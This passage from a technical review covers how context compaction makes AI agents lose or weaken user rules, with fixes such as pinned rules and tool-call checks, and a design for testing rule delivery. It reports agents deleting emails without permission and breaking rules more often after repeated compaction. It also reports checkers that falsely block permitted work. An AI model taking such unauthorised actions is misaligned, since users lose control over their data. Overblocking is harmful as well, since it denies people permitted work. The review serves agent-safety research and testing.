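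Pinning did not make the agents too cautious. Chen also tested three models on requests that the rules allowed, such as an email to a colleague inside the company. The models completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in the uncompacted history. Pinning 15 irrelevant rules alongside the relevant one caused no breaches.

The inbox experiment is less encouraging. When Wang and colleagues restated the lost instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam, and restating the instruction does not correct that. The agent may also have taken "continue" as the permission it was supposed to wait for. The user's original request is therefore worth pinning along with the restriction.

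Users often state rules in passing, so a person or program first has to find them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message as it arrived and copy any restrictions to a separate list, which the software added to the context after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the restrictions, and compliance rose from 54% to between 93% and 96%. The compliance test offered two answers, so 54% is little better than guessing. The software also needs a way to remove restrictions from the list when the user lifts them. Anthropic's service lets developers pause the model after compaction, so the software can add the list before the agent continues.

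Pinning works only for rules that the software can quote, as Chen acknowledges. For example, a user who has rejected three drafts for being too formal has expressed a preference without stating it as a rule.

### Present, intact and tied to the right thing

A summary can also damage a rule without removing it. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term "policy-carriage integrity" for the requirement that every applicable rule reaches the model, still forbids everything the original did, and still refers to the right person, object and condition. A rule might say to delete release files only if a certain check has passed. Leaving this rule out of the summary is eviction. Changing it to say that files should be cleaned up "when appropriate" is weakening, because the agent may now delete files before the check. Misbinding occurs when a rule refers to "this repository" and the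 agent has since moved to another one. A search for the rule's keywords would catch eviction but could miss weakening and misbinding. Rules should therefore name their objects in full, as in "the billing folder of the web shop" instead of "that folder".

Santos-Grueiro replayed logs from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, and varied how full the context was. A rule in the protected system area always survived. In OpenHands, a rule in the ordinary history survived until the history filled the context, and then the software dropped or weakened it every time. In one AutoGen setting, a rule there survived 15% of the time when the history would have filled half the context, and never when it would have filled three quarters or more. This was a stress test, since the original logs never filled more than about 11% of the context.

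The remedy is to check before each model call that all the applicable rules fit. In 48 deliberately overloaded cases, software without this check included as many rules as it could and called the model with an incomplete set 25 times. With the check, it stopped in those 25 cases instead. But the agent then does no work until someone makes room or splits the task.

A missing rule doesn't always lead to a breach. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 90 workplace tasks in which a forbidden tool was available, and none of them proposed a forbidden action. But the software had lost or damaged the rule in only 20 tasks, so the true breach rate in such cases could still be as high as about 14%. The tool descriptions also hinted at the rules. Differences in the requests probably explain most of the contrast with *Governance Decay*. Santos-Grueiro made neutral requests, such as finishing the maintenance,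 while Chen asked for something the rule forbade. A lost rule is most dangerous when the next request leads directly to the forbidden action.

### After several compactions

Long sessions go through compaction many times. In Chen's study, breaches rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. Pinning should prevent this because the software restores the rule from its own copy rather than from the previous summary.

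Repeated compaction also affects the agent's performance. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent can look up information again. With less room for context, the model MiniMax-M3 completed fewer tasks and became less consistent, solving some tasks in one run but not in the next. The decline was larger on longer tasks.

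They then measured how strongly recent steps influenced the agent's next action. At each decision, they sampled 24 possible next actions and compared them with those the model chose when it had the full history. The difference was 0.149 when the older summary was followed by the recent steps word for word, 0.233 when a new summary had absorbed the recent steps, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarising preserved only about 40% of the influence of the recent steps:

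(0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.4

In separate runs from 590 compaction points, the agent's first action hit an error about 11 percentage points more often after compaction than when the agent had the recent steps uncompressed. After compaction, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls.

None of this tested rules, but it suggests a risk for recent instructions. If compaction happens just after the user writes "change nothing yet, just tell me the cause", the summary may keep the words and still weaken their effect. It is safer to leave the latest user messages out of the summary and carry them over unchanged.

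Better summary prompts also help. Min and colleagues gave a model pairs of summaries and had it use the differences to rewrite the summary prompt. In each pair, one summary had led to fewer errors and repeated calls than the other. MiniMax-M3's success rate rose from 71.4% with OpenClaw's prompt to 77.1% with the new one, compared with 85.7% without compaction. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, the same prompt raised the rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% without compaction.

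### Rules that software can check

Software can enforce some rules even when a summary has dropped them from the model's context. Before running a tool call, it can compare the file path with the billing folder, or the price with the $10,000 limit, and block the call if it breaks a rule.

How many rules allow this depends on what the tool call contains. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, sorted the policies of three simulated customer-service departments by the information that a check would need:

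| What the check needs | Example | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tool call | A customer can add at most 2 GB of data | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| The conversation or an earlier lookup | The order is still pending | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| Proof that steps came in the right order | Lift a suspension only after the customer has paid all overdue bills | 2 | 1 | 27 |

The airline's booking call contains the whole reservation, so code can check the number of passengers or payment methods directly. The shop's calls contain little more than an order number, but code could still check them by looking up the order's status. The software could also replace the instruction "get the customer's explicit consent" with a button, so that no model has to judge whether a vague reply like "sure, I guess" counts as a yes.

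Other rules need judgement. The retail and telecom policies forbid subjective recommendations, which code can't detect by comparing numbers or file paths. Code can partly enforce the billing rule by refusing direct edits in the folder. Making the folder read-only for the agent's user account would also stop scripts from rewriting invoices there.

Kang and colleagues compared four ways of running a GPT-5.4 agent on 50 airline tasks, each attempted four times. ToolGuard checks tool calls with code written in advance. PolicyGuard has a second model check each proposed change. PolicyGuide, their own system, converts the policy into a flow chart. When the user sends a message, a second model finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and tells the agent what to do next.

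| System | Forbidden changes handled correctly | Permitted changes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 87% | 43% |
| ToolGuard | 97% | 21% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44% |
| PolicyGuide | 98% | 59% |

The code checks stopped most of the remaining breaches, but the agent completed only half as many permitted changes. False blocks are probably the reason, though the figures don't include a direct count of them. The agent completed 19% of permitted changes in all four attempts both with and without ToolGuard, so the drop came from changes that it completed in only some attempts without ToolGuard.

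PolicyGuide's advantage was largest for telecom, where order matters most. With PolicyGuide, the agent solved 61% of those tasks in all four attempts, compared with 19% without checks and 20% with PolicyGuard. In retail, the differences were too small to be significant. PolicyGuide keeps its place in the flow chart outside the conversation, so compaction doesn't affect it. But although it blocks an unauthorised change the first time, the change goes through if the agent immediately tries again. The agent also continues if the checking model fails with an error.

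Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a stricter system from Google. Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the user's request into a pattern of permitted tool calls, and software then checks every call against it. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in that list. For questions that code can't answer, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the pattern can pass a narrow yes-or-no question to a judge model.

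With four models, agents under Sapien stayed within a few percent of their normal success rate. Tiffany and colleagues also calculated that in the worst case, where an attacker fully controls the agent, the patterns would rule out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a test with shorter tasks, and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, which has longer ones. On Toolathlon, that is about twice as many as a simple list of permitted tools would rule out.

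A pattern written for Yue's request would probably have let the agent read emails but not delete them, even after compaction. However, Sapien derives its patterns from the user's request, so an organisation would have to enforce its standing rules separately.

### What the checks cost

Model-based checks are slower and more expensive than code checks. PolicyGuide made between 7 and 11 extra model calls per conversation, which cost $0.34 to $0.56, and conversations took about five and a half times as long. That may be acceptable for refunds but not for an agent that edits hundreds of files. It makes sense to reserve the checking model for actions that are hard to undo and that code can't assess.

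Checking models, like code, can produce false blocks. In an audit of 18 failures with PolicyGuide, ten happened because the checking model had the agent transfer the customer to a human too early. A refusal should therefore name the rule and the missing step, as Sapien's feedback does, so that the agent can correct the call.

Each check is also another version of the rule that someone has to maintain. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 draw the flow charts, but checked every chart by hand against the original policy. If the approval limit drops from $10,000 to $5,000, the system prompt, the pinned copy and the code all have to change together. Otherwise the agent may ask for approval that the code doesn't require, or promise a purchase that the code blocks. Storing the limit in one place and generating the rule text and the check from it avoids this.

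## Testing how rules are delivered on one's own agent

Results vary too much between chat models to predict how a particular agent will behave. A designer can compare ways of delivering rules by giving the same tasks to six versions, or arms, of their own agent that differ only in how policy text reaches the model. Comparing the arms can separately test the claims about old rules, extra text and duplicate policy text.

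### The six arms

Suppose an 800-token policy is in the system prompt in every arm of the test. By step 40, the context also contains 60,000 tokens of other text.

| Arm | What the software adds later | Context at step 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules once | Nothing | 60,800 |
| Retained copies | The policy at every step from the second on | 92,000 |
| Neutral padding | 800 tokens of unrelated text in the same places | 92,000 |
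| Transient copies | The policy at every step, removed after the call | 61,600 |
| Deltas | Only rules that are new, changed or withdrawn | 60,800 |
| Deltas with reminders | The same, plus a 15-token pointer at steps 5, 15, 25 and 35 | 60,860 |

The padding arm separates the effect of duplicate policy text from the effect of length, so it needs the most care. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of agent memory, used prompts with exactly the same number of tokens. A further control gave them the same beginning and end, so that the question started at the same position. The layout should match too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* had a small model keep a 400-step ledger, counting the records and flagging repeats. A list of useful codes before each record made the count wrong in 19 of 20 runs, and so did a list of irrelevant codes in the same format. The padding should therefore look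 like a policy, with numbered headings, but contain no commands that the model might try to obey.

The padding should also vary from step to step. If the agent then does worse with retained copies, a follow-up test that repeats one neutral block can show whether repetition alone is responsible.

If no rule changes and no compaction occurs, the "deltas" arm has the same context as the "rules once" arm, so any difference between their results is due to chance and can be used to gauge noise. Testing deltas requires separate sessions in which a rule changes partway through.

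The arms must differ only in their context, as in the experiment by Min and colleagues, who kept the model, its settings, the tools and the environment the same. They also froze their prompt templates in advance and recorded a hash, a short fingerprint, of every prompt they sent. The two arms with 92,000 tokens would reach a token threshold for compaction sooner than the others, so the designer should switch compaction off for the main test or trigger it at a fixed step.

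### Fresh instructions at set depths

The user gives a new test instruction at step 5, 20 or 40. Each session should contain only one, since an earlier test instruction would become part of the history for the next.

Software must be able to check whether the agent obeyed each test instruction. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced 25 types of these "verifiable instructions" for written answers. With an agent, software can also check files and tool calls. For example, it can test "change nothing yet, just tell me the cause" by comparing the project's files before and after the agent's next step. Other instructions it can check are "run only the login tests" and "write your findings to notes.txt". Using several instructions keeps the result from depending on the quirks of one.

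The instruction must not conflict with the policy. To test up to ten simultaneous instructions in *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) started from those 25 types, dropped ten that combined badly or that models rarely followed, and mapped the remaining conflicts. Even compatible rules can interfere with one another. Kutomanov points out that in the paper's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. A designer should therefore first test each fresh instruction with the policy in a short context, and keep only those that the agent nearly always follows there.

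In separate trials, the fresh instruction replaces an earlier one. For example, the user asks for a report named report.md at step 3 and changes the name to report.txt at step 40. The software should check for both files, because an agent that writes both has not fully followed the replacement.

The main score should cover only the step right after the fresh instruction, before further copies push it back in the context. A second score ten steps later can measure whether the agent still obeys it.

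### Five separate scores

The designer should record five results for each arm of the test: compliance with fresh instructions, compliance with standing prohibitions, compliance with standing requirements, task success, and tokens used. Compliance with a prohibition is informative only if the task gives the agent a reason to break it, such as a fault that is easiest to fix by editing a forbidden billing folder. The designer should compare compliance with task success, because an agent that gives up immediately also breaks no prohibitions.

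A combined score can hide errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* originally gave each line of the ledger a single label for its most important error. Once the count was wrong, every later line got the counting-error label, and the results left out any other mistakes in those lines. The paper had to recompute all its figures with separate scores. An average can also hide a loss on fresh instructions when a gain on standing rules offsets it.

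### How many sessions

To tell a compliance rate of p₁ from one of p₂, each arm needs about

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. For 90% against 80%, this gives

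n = (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.842 × 0.5)² / 0.01 ≈ 199

| Difference to detect | Trials per arm |
| --- | --- |
| 90% against 70% | 62 |
| 90% against 80% | 199 |
| 90% against 85% | 686 |

Detecting a 10-point difference at one depth with six arms takes 1,194 sessions, or 47,760 model calls if each session has 40 steps. Many published tests are much smaller. With the 30 trials per condition that Gamage used, a designer could reliably distinguish a 90% rate only from a rate of about 59% or lower.

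Replaying recorded sessions is a cheaper first test. The software loads a recorded history of 40 steps, inserts the copies or the padding, adds the fresh instruction and prompts the model for only the next step. This takes 1,194 calls and gives every arm the same recorded history. Replays can't measure task success or show how an early mistake affects later steps, so the designer still needs live sessions to confirm the result.

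### Pairing, repeated runs and several comparisons

Running the same tasks in every arm allows a paired analysis, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. McNemar's test, the usual choice for yes-or-no results, uses only the tasks on which two arms differ. If d is the share of such tasks, detecting a 10-point difference takes about

[1.96·√d + 0.842·√(d − 0.01)]² / 0.01

pairs. For 90% against 80%, d would be 26% if the outcomes in the two arms were unrelated, which requires 202 pairs. If the same hard tasks cause most failures in both arms and d is only 14%, 108 pairs are enough.

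Pairing doesn't remove chance variation between runs of the same task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, 60,000 runs in all. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst pass through the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and succeeded.

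Repeated runs therefore help, but they can't replace more tasks. In an example that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites, sampling more answers per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, though, so T tasks with k runs each are worth only

T·k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 40 tasks, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the 200 sessions are worth 67. No number of extra runs would bring that above 80. In a paired comparison, ρ refers to the differences between arms. The divisor, called the design effect, can be large in practice. It ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which used 13 runs per task. In *AMEL* (2026), 8,387 scores were worth about 870 independent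 ones. A designer should add tasks first, and when calculating the uncertainty, resample whole tasks instead of single runs. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this and for McNemar's test.

Testing many differences also produces false alarms. The designer should choose a few comparisons in advance, one for each claim:

- Old rules lose force: compliance with prohibitions in the "rules once" arm at step 5 against step 40.
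- Extra text hurts: compliance with fresh instructions in the padding arm against the "rules once" arm.
- Duplicates hurt: compliance with fresh instructions in the retained-copies arm against the padding arm.

Holm's correction compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. An unpaired test needs 266 trials per arm instead of 199 to keep 80% power at the strictest threshold. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 15 of 24 results were significant before the correction and 7 after it.

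### Reading the results

| Result | Reading |
| --- | --- |
| With rules once, the agent breaks more prohibitions at step 40 than at step 5 | Old rules lose force, through distance, imitation of earlier breaches or another cause |
| Fresh instructions do worse with retained copies than with padding | Duplicate policy text does harm beyond its length |
| Fresh instructions do equally badly with retained copies and padding, and better with rules once | Length does the harm |
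| Fresh instructions do equally well in all three of these arms | No measurable rot at that length |
| Fresh instructions do as badly with transient copies as with retained ones | The latest copy does the harm, so removing old copies won't help |
| Prohibitions do equally well with transient and retained copies, and worse with rules once | One recent copy is enough |
| Retained copies do worse than padding only when an instruction replaces an earlier one | The copies mainly make it harder to give up an old instruction |

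A test that finds no measurable rot may have missed a small effect. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) found a difference of 0.009 in a pilot that could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It concluded that the result was at least as consistent with a small effect as with none. A designer should decide before testing how large a loss would matter, then report the range of effects consistent with the data.

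### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show compliance and task success at step 40 for 300 tasks, with one live session per task in each arm.

| Arm (invented data) | Fresh instruction | Prohibitions | Requirements | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules once | 91% | 78% | 96% | 70% |
| Retained copies | 80% | 90% | 97% | 67% |
| Neutral padding | 88% | 76% | 95% | 68% |
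| Transient copies | 90% | 91% | 97% | 71% |
| Deltas | 90% | 79% | 96% | 69% |
| Deltas with reminders | 90% | 87% | 97% | 70% |

Suppose that the agent given its rules only once obeyed the prohibitions in 90% of sessions at step 5 and 78% at step 40. That drop is statistically significant (p < 0.001, assuming 54 tasks got worse and 18 got better), so this agent does follow rules less reliably as they age. Context length is probably not the main reason, since adding 31,200 tokens of padding lowered compliance with the prohibitions by only another 2 points. The designer should check whether the breaches follow earlier breaches.

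The agent followed fresh instructions 3 percentage points less often in the padding arm than in the "rules once" arm. If it obeyed only without padding on 21 tasks and only with padding on 12, the difference has p = 0.16. The data are compatible with anything from a 1-point gain to a 7-point loss, so it remains unclear whether length does harm.

The agent obeyed 8 percentage points less often with retained copies than with padding, and the likely range for this loss is 4 to 12 points. If it obeyed only with padding on 36 tasks and only with retained copies on 12, then p = 0.0007, which passes Holm's correction. In this agent, duplicate policy text reduces compliance with fresh instructions more than other text of the same length does.

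Retained copies scored 11 points lower than rules once on fresh instructions. Averaging the three compliance scores would have hidden this drop, because the average is 89.0% for retained copies and 88.3% for rules once.

The agent followed prohibitions as well with transient copies of the rules as with retained ones, and it avoided the drop in following fresh instructions that retained copies caused. Reminders came within 4 points of transient copies with far fewer tokens, but 300 tasks are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The 1-point differences between "deltas" and "rules once" are due to chance, because the contexts were the same.

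### Errors that spoil the test

Copies and padding should go before the user's message in every arm, because putting copies after it would mix the effect of the copy with the effect of its position. Always testing right after a reminder can also distort the result, so step 40 in the schedule above falls halfway between two reminders.

If the agent in one arm of a test breaks a rule early, it may go on to imitate its own mistake, and the designer could wrongly blame the later violations on the text that the software added. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying error-free histories, but their arithmetic task had no files to keep consistent. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns against correcting only the record. If an agent has edited a billing file, the designer needs to restore the file as well as remove the edit from the history.

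Using a language model as the judge can hide the decline the test is meant to detect. Harada and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of a program. By the program's count, 57.4% of answers followed every instruction when there were five, and 21.3% did when there were ten. GPT-4o's figures were 81.5% and 65.7%. It overstated compliance with ten instructions threefold and reported a drop of 16 points when the actual drop was 36. Language models can also rate their own answers higher, as Kutomanov notes of GPT-4o and Gemini.

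If a rule requires a judge, the designer should check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand in every arm and hide which arm each answer came from. Programs that check answers also need spot checks. Kutomanov mentions one that missed a required phrase because the model had highlighted it.

Tests are also often shorter than real sessions. A result at 20,000 tokens is weak evidence about sessions that reach 150,000, so the designer should base test lengths on logs of the agent's longest ordinary sessions. The designer should also test again when the model changes, because models differ in how they use long contexts. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) used three models for this reason when it compared 65 ways of compressing an agent's context, and it ran every combination of method, task and model three times to measure chance variation.

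### Published methods to borrow

Gamage's experiment, which uses set depths and a padding arm, is a good starting point, and anyone can download its rule-checking code. But the experiment has no arm that repeats the rules.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* does have such an arm. Before each record in the ledger, the software inserted the rules, irrelevant text or nothing, and it removed the insertion after the call. One of the rules was to flag repeated records. The irrelevant text was longer than the rules but had little visible effect on how well the model did this. The model did worse when the software inserted the rules. All eight of those runs made a flagging error within 25 steps, while none of the runs without an insertion did.

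One would expect this pattern if repeated policy text did harm beyond the effect of its length, and it occurred with transient copies. But it comes from a few runs with Qwen3-8B, a small model that was not reasoning before it answered, and the paper describes it as an observation, not a tested result. The runs also included no fresh instructions, so a designer who borrows the method has to add them.
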